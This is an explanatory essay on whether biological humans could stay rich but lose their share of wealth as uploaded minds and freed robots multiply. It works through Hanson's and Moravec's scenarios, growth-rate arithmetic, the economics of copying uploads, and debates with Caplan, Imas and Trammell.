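# Could biological humans keep their share of wealth as uploaded minds and freed robots multiply?

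## The claim, its terms and the arithmetic of shares

Since at least the early 1990s, writers on the long-run future have asked what would happen to ordinary people in an economy where machines do nearly all the work. One answer is that they could become very rich while their share of total wealth became very small. Machines would make the economy grow fast, which would enrich anyone who owned part of it. But if some machines also owned wealth, and their holdings grew even slightly faster, the share held by biological humans would keep falling.

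The economist Robin Hanson set out one version of this in his essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. Anyone who does not want to be one of those few, he wrote, should get used to the idea of their descendants holding a declining fraction of total wealth and population, as "a rich but marginalized lineage".

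The two adjectives need separate arguments, because a family's wealth can grow a thousandfold while its share of the total falls by half, and evidence for the growth is not evidence for the fall. Hanson's warning applies most clearly to people who never upload, but it also covers people who upload and then decline to make copies of themselves.

### Who the owners are

A biological human is a person whose mind still runs on a living brain. An upload is a working computer model of one particular person's brain, which Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, calls a brain emulation, or em for short. In the 1994 essay, he described how one might be made. Scientists would learn how the brain's small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) behave, well enough to predict how each part's state changes as it interacts with the others. They would then take apart a real brain,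 record each part's state and connections, and run a model of all the parts together on a computer. They wouldn't have to understand how the brain thinks, and Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

A chatbot that has learned to talk like someone is not an upload in this sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing, because the same causes are at work in it as in the person's brain.

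The most important economic feature of uploads is that they can be copied. An operator can read out the state of an upload's brain and write it to new hardware, creating a second mind with the same past. The two minds then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or schooling. Hardware also determines how fast an upload runs, and in 2016 Hanson guessed that a typical upload would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

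A freed robot is an artificial agent, with or without a body, that owns itself and what it earns. It need not be derived from a human brain. Most robots in the scenarios below are not free. They work for an owner, who receives their earnings. Robots that belong to biological humans are human assets, so they do not lower the human share of wealth, however numerous or productive they become. A machine can lower that share only if it owns something. In this report, "digital mind" means any upload or artificial agent, whether free or owned.

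None of these definitions requires a machine to feel anything. Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an upload has an inner life, but answered that it must at least act as if it did. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that robots without mental states would no more consume their wages than his toaster eats bread. A lack of feeling would change how much anyone should mind the outcome, but it would not change how property is divided, since a company can own a building without feeling anything.

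### Moravec's robots

The idea of freed robots comes from a different line of thought. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, then at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, expected robots as generally competent as humans between 2030 and 2040, and asked who would own what afterwards.

Moravec began with shareholders, who under present law still own a firm until they sell, even if it replaces its workers with something more efficient. Full automation would therefore leave human owners collecting the profits and everyone else trying to earn a living by serving them. Moravec did not think a democratic majority would put up with this for long. People would vote to tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert in the US government, to give every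 citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

Moravec expected robots to have no vote, because he saw neither precedent nor motive for giving them one. He expected people to have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since their makers could build them to enjoy it. Robot companies would own property and sign contracts, as corporations do now, and their largest expense would be tax. Laws written into their software would keep them honest. Up to this point, machines hold property only through companies that humans own and tax, so nothing threatens the human share of wealth.

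In Moravec's scenario, the threat comes from space. He wanted to keep Earth safe for people, so anyone who wished to become a machine beyond certain limits would have to give up their legal status as a human, including the vote, the subsidized income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead elsewhere in the solar system. Some companies' research divisions in space would also lose their owner when the parent firm on Earth failed. Moravec called both groups "Exes". They would pay no tax and redesign themselves as they liked, and the built-in laws of the former companies would fade as the machines altered themselves. He expected space, with harder competition and fewer rules, to develop faster than what he called Earth's tame economy.

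Moravec never calculated anyone's share of wealth, but he supplied two inputs for the calculation: a first endowment held by machines (the severance payment or the orphaned factory) and a reason for it to grow faster than property on Earth. Unlike Hanson's humans, his live largely on taxes, so their income lasts only as long as their votes bind the companies. He noted that communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his later book, describes the robot corporations as "owned only nominally by people"; people can keep legal title after they no longer make the decisions.

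### The argument in steps

With uploads and freed robots both in view, the argument runs like this:

1. Machines become able to do nearly all work, and they multiply quickly, because factories can turn out new ones as fast as someone pays for them.
2. Biological humans start out with most of the world's assets.
3. Some digital minds come to own wealth.
4. Wealth in the hands of digital minds grows faster than wealth in the hands of biological humans, and goes on doing so.
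5. Human property rights hold, and the things that people need stay affordable.
6. Therefore biological humans grow richer while their share of all wealth tends to zero.

The falling share follows from steps 3 and 4 alone, which say that digital minds own something and that what they own grows faster than human wealth. The other steps support the claim that humans become rich. If machines do the work and multiply, returns on capital should be high; if humans hold most of the capital, they collect most of those returns; and if nobody takes the capital away or prices them out of food and housing, they are rich in a sense worth having. Someone could reject the faster growth and still expect humans to become rich, or accept every step about shares and expect them to end up poor because the owners of the other 99% take the last 1%.

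Step 2 concerns humans as a group, which obscures differences in what individuals own. People who own nothing except their ability to work would gain nothing directly from rising asset prices, so the lineage is rich only if it owned assets when wages fell. Hanson wrote in 2016 that once robots do the jobs, humans without enough assets, insurance or charity "could starve". In 1994 he advised readers to prepare by diversifying, for instance into mutual funds and real estate, and if possible by selling off fractions of their future wages.

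### Wealth, share, income, numbers and power

The word "share" invites confusion, because the two scenarios contain at least five quantities that can move in different directions.

Absolute wealth is what a group's assets would buy. Wealth share is the group's assets divided by all assets. In 1994 Hanson used a broader measure, the market value of all capital, including "human capital", the value of people's ability to earn wages. He thought that most wealth was human capital and would remain so until uploads arrived. By his measure, a collapse in wages immediately destroys much of biological humans' wealth, even if they keep all their stocks and houses. The arithmetic below counts only assets that someone can hold title to and sell, so the same collapse lowers human income but leaves the human share unchanged.

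Income share also counts wages, so it can differ widely from wealth share. Suppose that biological humans own 90% of all assets and no longer work, that assets yield 40% of all income, and that the wages of digital minds make up the other 60%. Humans then receive 90% of 40%, which is 36% of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, makes the general point that concentrated ownership of something drives income inequality only if that thing generates a large part of overall income. If the digital minds are not free, the 60% goes to whoever owns them, and the human share of income rises to 90% or more.

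Population share could fall much faster than either. In Hanson's 2016 chapter, uploads multiply towards trillions. Against one trillion uploads, eight billion biological humans would be less than 1% of all minds. If those humans still held 90% of the assets, the average human would own about 1,100 times as much as the average upload. Caplan reads Hanson in roughly this way. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he describes uploads vastly outnumbering humans, while humans keep most of the wealth as pure rentiers, people who live off property and produce nothing. His slogan for this arrangement, in the Econlib piece, was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought that growing populations make societies richer, while Thomas Malthus thought that populations grow until people have barely enough to survive.

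Caplan's snapshot and the 1994 conclusion are compatible, because humans might hold most of the wealth in the first years of an upload economy and very little of it later. The snapshot is harder to reconcile with Hanson's 2016 chapter, which says that uploads "could easily buy the rest of the Earth" but would not care enough to bother. Uploads who could buy that much land would not obviously be poorer than humans, unless land far from their cities had become very cheap.

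Power need not follow wealth. In Moravec's scenario, robots run the factories and design the products, but humans control the robots because humans vote. Hanson expected upload democracies to weight votes by how fast each mind runs, which would give a biological human, with a slow brain, very little say however much they owned. A group's share of wealth is therefore poor evidence of whether it makes the rules on which the safety of that wealth depends.

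### How a share shrinks while wealth grows

One accounting rule governs any group's wealth:

growth rate of wealth = return − spending rate + (saved wages ÷ wealth)

The return is what the assets earn in a year, as a fraction of their value. The spending rate is the fraction of its wealth that the group consumes each year. Saved wages are the wages the group doesn't spend. Suppose a group has assets of $1,000 billion, which earn 10%, or $100 billion, in a year. The group spends $40 billion out of its wealth, a rate of 4%, and saves $20 billion from its wages, which is 2% of its wealth. Its wealth grows by $80 billion, or 8%.

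A gap in growth between two groups has to come from one of those three terms. If biological humans and digital minds both earn 26%, but the humans spend 6% of their wealth and the digital minds spend 1%, then human wealth grows at 20% and digital wealth at 25%, with no difference in skill. A gap in returns would have the same effect. Saved wages help most when a newly freed robot owns almost nothing and a modest sum doubles its wealth. They add less to its growth rate as its wealth grows, unless its wages grow at the same pace.

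There is evidence of such gaps among human fortunes. *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that the economist Thomas Piketty argues the capital of the rich outgrows that of the poor, mainly because the rich earn higher returns and partly because they save more. America's largest university endowments did unusually well between 1980 and 2010, and the bigger the endowment at the start, the better it did. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. The endowments show that a gap in growth can last for decades under ordinary property law, but not that digital minds would be the ones growing richer faster. If higher returns come from size, large human funds would have the advantage at first, because a newly freed robot would be a very small investor.

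The rule leaves out transfers. Taxes, gifts and theft would each need their own term, and so would people who move from one group to the other. If a woman worth $10 million uploads herself, $10 million moves from biological to digital wealth without any change in growth rates. If rich people were especially keen to upload, the biological share could fall a long way even if digital wealth grew no faster than biological wealth.

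Now let H be the wealth of biological humans and M the wealth that digital minds own, with starting values H₀ and M₀. If the two grow at steady rates, and d is the rate for M minus the rate for H, then after t years:

human share = 1 ÷ (1 + (M₀ ÷ H₀) × e^(d × t))

Only the difference between the growth rates appears in the formula, but humans get richer as long as their own rate is above zero. They therefore become rich but marginalized when their wealth grows and machine-owned wealth grows faster.

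Suppose biological humans begin with 99% of all wealth. Their wealth grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year and machine-owned wealth at 25%, equivalent to annual increases of about 22% and 28%. The figures below set initial human wealth to 1.

| Years | Human wealth | Machine-owned wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 50 | 22,000 | 2,700 | 89% |
| 92 | 98 million | 98 million | 50% |
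| 150 | 11 trillion | 195 trillion | 5% |
| 184 | 9,600 trillion | 960,000 trillion | 1% |

Parity comes after about 92 years, when biological humans are about 100 million times as wealthy as they were at the start. Their share falls to 1% after about another 92 years, even though their wealth grows every year.

The human share falls slowly at first, then faster. It drops by about 0.05 percentage points in the first year and is still 89% after 50 years, but as it nears 50% it falls by more than a point a year. People living through the early decades would have good reason to feel pleased and little reason to think their position was changing.

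As long as digital minds start with some wealth, the size of their initial share affects when they reach parity with biological humans, but not the final outcome. Starting biological humans at 99.9% of wealth would delay parity by only 46 years. If digital minds started with a millionth of the world's wealth, parity would take about 276 years. But if they own nothing and can acquire nothing, the human share stays at 100% for ever, however productive they are.

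The gap in growth rates matters much more. If the gap is one percentage point instead of five, parity takes about 460 years. With no gap, biological humans keep their 99% share whether both sides grow at 2% or at 2,000%. If human wealth grew faster than the other side's, the human share would rise towards 100% by the same formula.

How long the gap lasts matters as well as its size, which is why step 4 has its last clause. Suppose the gap starts at five points and halves every 20 years, perhaps because human investors learn to copy what the machines do. The human share then falls from 99% to about 96% and stops there, so humans are not marginalized. For the share to tend to zero, the gap must never close, or must close so slowly that the yearly differences add up without limit. That is a strong assumption about two groups of investors who can buy into the same economy.

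Faster growth can shorten the wait for parity. Hanson suggested in 2016 that an economy run by robots might double roughly every month, while today's takes about fifteen years. If machine-owned wealth doubled every month and human wealth every 1.05 months, the lag of about a day and a half per doubling would amount to a gap of about 40 percentage points a year, and parity would arrive in under 12 years. By then human wealth would have multiplied by a number forty digits long. No one should expect a physical economy to grow that much. All these rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured how fast a freed robot's savings grow.

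The formula also tracks only each group's total wealth. Wealth per head grows at the group's rate minus its population growth. Hanson thought that economic growth, if it kept accelerating, would soon exceed the maximum human birth rate, so biological humans' wealth per head should rise. Digital minds have no such limit on how fast they can multiply. If their total wealth grew 25% a year and their numbers 30%, their wealth per head would fall even as they took over the economy. Biological humans could then have a marginal share of total wealth and still be individually much richer than the digital minds around them.

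### Which comes first

In "If Uploads Come First" (1994), Hanson asked what would follow if uploads arrived before human-level artificial intelligence. He claimed only that they might, though he thought the scenario rather likely as such scenarios go. After nine years as an AI researcher, he had the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest engineering problems. Computer hardware would keep improving regardless, so a machine as powerful as a brain could exist long before anyone knew what to program it with. Copying an existing brain would avoid the need to design a mind.

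By 2016 he was more willing to forecast that order. He thought the computing, scanning and cell modelling that uploads require would all probably arrive within about a century, while ordinary robots would need two to four centuries to take over almost all jobs. He based the second estimate on informally asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At 10% every twenty years the whole distance takes two hundred years, and at 5% it takes four hundred, but both figures assume that the pace never changes.

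The order now looks reversed, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reported in September 2026 that researchers had charted all of the more than 166,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. But Mineault (2026), a neuroscientist responding to a wave of online demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, insists that nobody has uploaded a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 neurons had been fully proofread in human brain tissue. In a survey of 67 experts, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) found a median probability of 50% that the first computer system with subjective experience will be a machine-learning system, and 15% that it will be a brain simulation.

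The arithmetic of shares does not depend on where a mind came from, since the formula contains only two growth rates and a starting split. Hanson noted in 1994 that his advice to diversify would be the same if AI came first.

The order does affect how easily digital minds come to own anything. People who upload already have assets and will expect to keep them. An artificial agent starts out as somebody's property, and Hanson compared a world of loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself. The owners in that world grow rich and hardly need to work, and the human share of wealth stays the same until robots are freed.

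## Copying, wages and who profits from new minds

Uploads may not become numerous even if they can be copied, because a mind might refuse to be copied and someone has to pay for the hardware. In the 1994 essay, Hanson worked through the decision of whether to make copies, using the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer.

### The contract lawyer's offer

Hanson imagines a lawyer who doesn't care whether the world holds more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep whatever only one of them can have, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and the copy would start without it. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. In practice, the copy's wages, plus interest on any wealth it started with, would have to cover some minimum standard of living.

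The copy could even start in debt. If wages are far enough above the minimum, a lender can advance the price of a brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. Copying can therefore happen even if nobody wants more uploads for their own sake, because the lender earns interest and the lawyer doesn't object.

Suppose the hardware for a copy costs $10,000 and never wears out, and loans carry 20% annual interest. Running costs are $3,000 a year, including electricity, cooling, space and small comforts for the copy. If contract lawyers earn $8,000 a year, a copy spends $3,000 on running costs, pays $2,000 in interest and saves $3,000. The lawyer agrees to more copies, and each one competes for the same legal work and pushes the wage down.

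| Yearly wage | Running costs | Lender receives | Copy in debt saves | Copy without debt saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $6,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

Copying stops when the wage falls to $5,000, because a copy then has nothing left to save after covering its running costs and paying the lender a 20% return. If lenders misjudge the market and the wage slips to $4,500, existing copies keep working because they can still cover their running costs. But each can pay only $1,500 in interest, so lenders earn 15% and stop financing new copies until demand for lawyers catches up. If lenders accepted 10%, copying would continue until the wage reached $4,000.

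Hanson conceded that most uploads might turn such offers down. His argument depended only on a few accepting, provided there were enough of them that they couldn't collude to keep wages up. The wage would then fall to the lowest any capable upload would accept. Many of the original contract lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of contract lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one person. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out the borrowers who ask for the least.

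Biological lawyers compete with uploads in the same market. Hanson's wages are per unit of work, not per hour, so slower workers earn even less. If the $10,000 machine runs an upload at ten times human speed, a biological lawyer who drafts one contract for every ten of the upload's earns $500 a year when the upload earns $5,000.

He expected some delay. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Most learning on the job comes from watching co-workers, which takes time, and a family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work. But a trade that no upload knows would protect human workers only temporarily, since a copy could borrow money to pay for its training as well as its hardware.

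Copying would continue until either no capable upload thought another copy worth making at the going wage, or living standards were so low that cutting them further would reduce a worker's output by more than it saved. Hanson expected uploads' reluctance to make copies to fade, because those who minded hardship least would make the most copies. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he described the result as wages that barely cover the cost of existing.

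### Who keeps the return

A huge population of this kind may have no net wealth. A million copies at the $5,000 wage earn $5 billion a year, spend $3 billion on running costs and pay $2 billion to their lenders. They may hold title to $10 billion of hardware, but they owe $10 billion on it. A trillion copies on the same terms would also have zero net wealth. If biological humans made all the loans, they would own all the wealth despite being a tiny minority.

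Hanson's 1994 warning mentions wealth and population in one phrase and overlooks the possibility that copies could outnumber humans without owning most of the wealth. He also counts human capital as wealth, which makes this possibility harder to see. If a copy's human capital is valued at its whole future wage, $5,000 a year is worth $25,000 at a 20% discount rate. After subtracting the $10,000 loan, the copy appears to have $15,000, and a trillion such copies would appear to own most of the world. But $15,000 at 20% yields $3,000 a year, all of which the copy must spend to keep running, so it can't invest that money or leave it to anyone. If wealth includes only assets that an owner could sell, the copy has none.

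In 2006 Hanson argued by email with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called his scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hughes asked whether a few uploads would get rich or all would be equally poor. Hanson answered that the scenario fitted either high or low concentration of capital, and that he was not predicting a few very rich uploads. He also found it hard to say who the poor would be, because each copy of a heavily copied mind would be poor, but all the copies together might be among the richest families. In his scenario, biological humans would have far higher incomes than uploads, though some humans could be worse off relative to what they need to survive.

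Caplan drew the stronger conclusion that humans would hold 100% of wealth whatever happened, because he expected all uploads to be slaves. Hanson reports this in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Caplan was rejecting the estimate in Hanson's 2016 book on an upload economy, *The Age of Em*, that the fraction of income humans control would slowly fall. The loan example leads to nearly the same result without slavery, because even free uploads own nothing if they all start in debt and wages are already as low as they can go.

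### How uploads could come to own something

Digital minds can acquire wealth only if some of them earn more than the floor or start with assets. The easiest way to earn more is to arrive early. While the wage is $8,000, a copy can repay its loan in under three years by putting its whole surplus toward it. After that it has $2,000 a year left even when the wage falls to $5,000, because it keeps the return that used to go to the lender. Hanson thought the first uploads might have a lasting advantage if scanning a new brain cost much more than copying an existing upload, or if hardware were cheap enough to run even the earliest uploads very fast. They would have more experience, lower costs and a record that employers could check.

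However, this doesn't make the upload's wealth grow faster than the lender's. Once the wage is at the floor, an upload that owns its $10,000 machine earns 20% on it, and so does a lender with $10,000 out on loan. If both reinvest all their earnings, their wealth grows at the same rate. Early scarcity gives digital minds some initial wealth, but not a lasting advantage in how fast it grows.

A family of copies could also keep its own numbers down. Suppose only one family has mastered a speciality, and clients would hire 1,000 of its members at $8,000 a year or 2,500 at $5,000. The family collects a surplus of $3 million a year if it stops at 1,000, but none if it grows to 2,500. Hanson compared this with software, which firms sell for well above the cost of one more copy to recover their development costs, and he thought some families would centralize decisions about copying for this reason.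 The comparison also suggests that the gains might be modest, because part of the surplus has to repay whoever financed the training, and the rest lasts only until a rival family learns the trade.

Equity is another route to wealth. Hanson noted that financing a copy might involve shared risk, making it more like a joint investment than a simple loan. An upload that starts a company and keeps a tenth of the shares becomes rich if the company succeeds, however low wages are in its trade. The investors who own the other nine tenths together gain more, and at first most of them would presumably be biological humans.

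An upload may begin with an endowment, because the person who uploaded already had property or because a parent gives some of its property to a copy. An endowed copy can work for less than everyone else. If it lends out $5,000 at 20%, it earns $1,000 a year in interest and can live on a wage of $4,000. But because it spends the interest, its $5,000 doesn't grow, while other people's savings compound. Hanson expected uploads who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked the idea, to lose out in the long run in both wealth and numbers.

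### What biological humans would have to own

Hanson argued that most people who never upload could be better off, even after losing their wages. They would need to hold similar mixes of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and loan repayments would have to take a large enough share of upload wages. In the example, repayments take 25% of a wage of $8,000 and 40% of a wage of $5,000, which is $2,000 in both cases. Competition among uploads therefore helps human investors, who collect interest on more copies as wages fall.

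The loans also have to be enforceable. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse any upload whose family included a deliberate defaulter, or lend to a whole family at once, and the law would have to permit both. He was less confident that people would diversify. Tax rules that favour owning a house discourage it, and people who could have spread their assets might not bother and then expect politicians to rescue them. In that case he preferred taxing uploads and copying to banning them. He admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

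Hughes, who owned mutual funds, was not reassured. He said most people had little confidence they would be better off in such a world. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, would have welcomed a plan to give everyone fund shares, and favoured strong regulation to slow the transition. Hanson replied that the only way to keep upload wages far above the cost of making uploads was to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing. In the example, a wage of $8,000 lasts only if someone forbids every copy that would work for less. This is a good answer to a demand for high upload wages, but it doesn't address how people who own no shares would fare.

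### The growth model

A few years later Hanson put the mechanism into equations. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the first results, and the full paper is Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He began with a standard production formula:

output = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. Hanson then defined labour as human workers plus machines able to replace them. As long as such machines cost more than human workers, nobody builds any, and ordinary computers raise human wages by making people more productive. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build them until a machine's wage just covers the cost of financing it, and humans doing the same work get the same wage.

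In steady growth, the model gives:

growth of output = (a + α × h + γ × c) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set a at 1% and h at 1.5%, and had computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. With α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, output grows 4.3% a year, close to the historical pace. When machines can do human jobs, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour moves over to computers. Then α is zero, γ is 0.27, and growth jumps to 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months. The labour force used to grow at 1.5% a year, and now investors can expand it as fast as cheaper computers make that pay.

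Falling hardware prices also change the loan example, which ignored depreciation. If prices halve every two years, a $10,000 machine loses about $2,900 of its value in the first year. The lender now needs about $4,900 a year to earn 20%, and adding $3,000 of running costs puts the initial floor wage near $7,900. A year later a new machine costs about $7,100 and the floor is near $6,500. The floor keeps falling towards the $3,000 of running costs. Hanson's model has no separate running costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

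Income per person can still rise steeply in the model if humans own a constant fraction of capital. Hanson assumed that the fraction stays constant rather than deriving it. He noted that investors could get their money back from free machines that repay debts or from machines they own outright, with the same output and wages either way. The model therefore supports the claim that human owners could become rich, but it provides no evidence that their share would fall.

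Its numbers also deserve caution. Hanson chose conservative assumptions, such as diminishing returns when all inputs expand together. When he instead let technology improve with production experience, lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate at all. He kept the more conservative version for this reason, but a result so sensitive to a hundredth of one exponent can't be used to predict how fast a real economy would grow. He also cited his own projection from historical trends, whose median estimate was that the world economy would shift to doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainties were large, and 2025 passed without any such change.

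### Would people pay for people?

The model assumes machines can replace humans in every job, but customers may not want that. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, yoga tapes have not replaced yoga instructors and seem, if anything, to have increased demand for them.

The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, developed this objection in a June 2026 interview that he and Trammell gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that customers value partly because a human took part. He thinks doctors are a better example than ballerinas. A machine could take over the paperwork and phone calls that make up much of a doctor's job, but patients might pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to bid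 real money for an art print. When bidders were told that the print was the only one, they offered much more if they were also told that a person had made it. Telling them that there were 500 greatly reduced their offers for the human-made print but didn't change their offers for the AI-made one.

Hanson had allowed for something similar. If some work remains human-only and keeps labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. But human wages then rise with output, at roughly 30% a year on his figures, instead of falling with the price of computers. The prediction that human wages will fall would therefore fail if customers insisted on humans for even a small part of what they buy.

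Trammell replied that machines also create new things to buy. A Mongolian trying to predict the effects of automation centuries ago might have reasoned that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horse-like transport they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people found many other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he said it could go either way. Imas agreed that labour's share of income could fall to zero if new machine-made goods appear fast enough and nothing comparable happens in human services. He also stressed that economists can't yet settle the question because, for most jobs, nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to have a human do them.

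High human wages would not by themselves raise the human share of wealth. When one biological human pays another for a yoga class, the money stays within the group. Human services would raise the share only if digital minds bought them, and Imas said he had "absolutely no prior" that an autonomous AI would prefer dealing with humans. Uploads might prefer it, since they inherit human tastes, but another upload could offer them a human mind for far less money and at their own speed. It is unclear whether customers would value the ten-thousandth copy of a beloved therapist. The art-print result suggests that copying might destroy much of the premium, though a therapist is very different from a print.

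### Could output double every month?

Hanson's later forecasts went far beyond 45% a year. In an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by Econlib (2008), he argued that a third acceleration like those brought by farming and industry would speed growth up by 60 to 250 times, and he expected the economy to double in a week to a month. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so a week looks too fast even on his own premises. *The Age of Em* added an argument from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can make about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks.

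Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), called monthly doubling its "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, starting with something as mundane as zoning. He argued that even the friendliest governments have regulatory hurdles, and that natural resources and good locations run short. If uploads are bad at any crucial task, everyone must wait for slow biological humans to do it. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate.

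Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that one could have made the same case against farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that cleared such obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which gives somebody a strong reason to try. Caplan replied for Econlib (2016) that doubling the economy every month requires clearing a whole accelerating series of bottlenecks. He put the chance of such growth, given uploads, at one in a million at most, and predicted, without having done a survey, that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would side with him.

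Aghion, Jones and Jones, three economists writing about AI and growth, offer a more careful version of the bottleneck objection. They suggest that growth may be limited by what is essential but hard to improve, rather than by what an economy does well. If construction permits take a year, a thousand times as many engineers would do little to get a power station built sooner. Hanson's formula largely excludes such bottlenecks, because in it more of one input can always make up for less of another.

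The historical evidence is also weaker than the ratios suggest. A sixtyfold acceleration to today's pace raised annual growth by less than five percentage points, from under 0.1% to nearly 5%, whereas doubling every month would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the sceptical side observes that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world without causing explosive growth. None of them could replace workers in general, though, and Hanson's result depends on that ability. Caplan has the better case on monthly doubling, but his claim that the growth rate can barely double rests mostly on a general distrust of dramatic predictions.

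Even at Caplan's ceiling, human investors could do well. If the world economy doubled every seven and a half years, an investor whose wealth grew at the same rate would be ten times as rich after 25 years. The fall in wages doesn't depend on explosive growth either, since it requires only that a machine can do the job for less than a person.

Bottlenecks would affect who profits from new minds as well as how fast they multiply. Suppose upload wages stay at $8,000 because the world can't build enough hardware. Would-be copies then compete for the machines that exist, and the price of a machine rises from $10,000 to $25,000. At that price, a 20% return equals the entire $5,000 left after running costs, so the surplus goes to whoever already owned the hardware. If instead the law limits how many copies a mind may make, hardware stays cheap and the same surplus goes to the uploads who already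 exist, provided they are free to keep it.

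## Saving, patience and selection

An upload can spend or invest its surplus, and so can the biological human who lent it money. If both earn the same return, but the human spends 2% of their wealth each year and the upload spends 0.5%, the upload's wealth will grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster. If they start with equal wealth, the upload will be twice as rich in 46 years.

Economists usually trace such differences to the discount rate, which measures how fast a person's concern for future wellbeing falls with distance in time. At 2% a year, a pleasure 35 years away counts about half as much as the same pleasure today. The link to spending is simplest under logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Take an owner who has wealth W, no wages, a return of r and a discount rate of ρ. Waiting earns r and costs ρ, and the owner's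 best plan is to let spending grow at r − ρ. The plan must also be affordable, so all future spending, valued today at the market return, has to add up to W:

W = ∫ c₀ × e^((r − ρ) × t) × e^(−r × t) dt = c₀ ÷ ρ

Here c₀ is spending at the start and the sum runs over all future time. So c₀ = ρ × W, and the spending rate equals the discount rate regardless of the return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the owner richer and more willing to spend, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

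If biological humans discount at 2% a year and digital minds at 0.5%, the human share of wealth falls from 99% to 50% in ln(99) ÷ 0.015, or about 306 years, and to 1% after another 306. The rate of return doesn't affect those dates, but it determines whether human wealth grows or shrinks in the meantime. By the time the human share reaches 50%, human wealth has grown nearly 10,000-fold at a 5% return, but has fallen by about 95% at a 1% return.

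### The most patient owner

At the end of a 1928 paper on saving, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved that a simple economy of this kind has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the economy always approaches that state and that the other households have no capital after some finite time.

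In their model, a fixed number of households live forever, foresee all prices, earn wages and cannot borrow. Each extra unit of capital produces less than the one before, so saving pushes the return down. The most patient household keeps saving until the return, after wear and tear, falls to its discount rate. Everyone else then earns too little on capital to make waiting worthwhile, so they gradually spend all their capital and live on their wages.

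This is a much worse outcome for humans than the one Hanson described. With the discount rates above, the return would settle at 0.5%. A human who kept spending 2% of their wealth a year would see it halve every 46 years, and would earn hardly any wage in an upload economy. Humans can become rich as their share shrinks only if something keeps the return high. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, full automation would, because robots stay useful as they multiply, unlike hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to use them.

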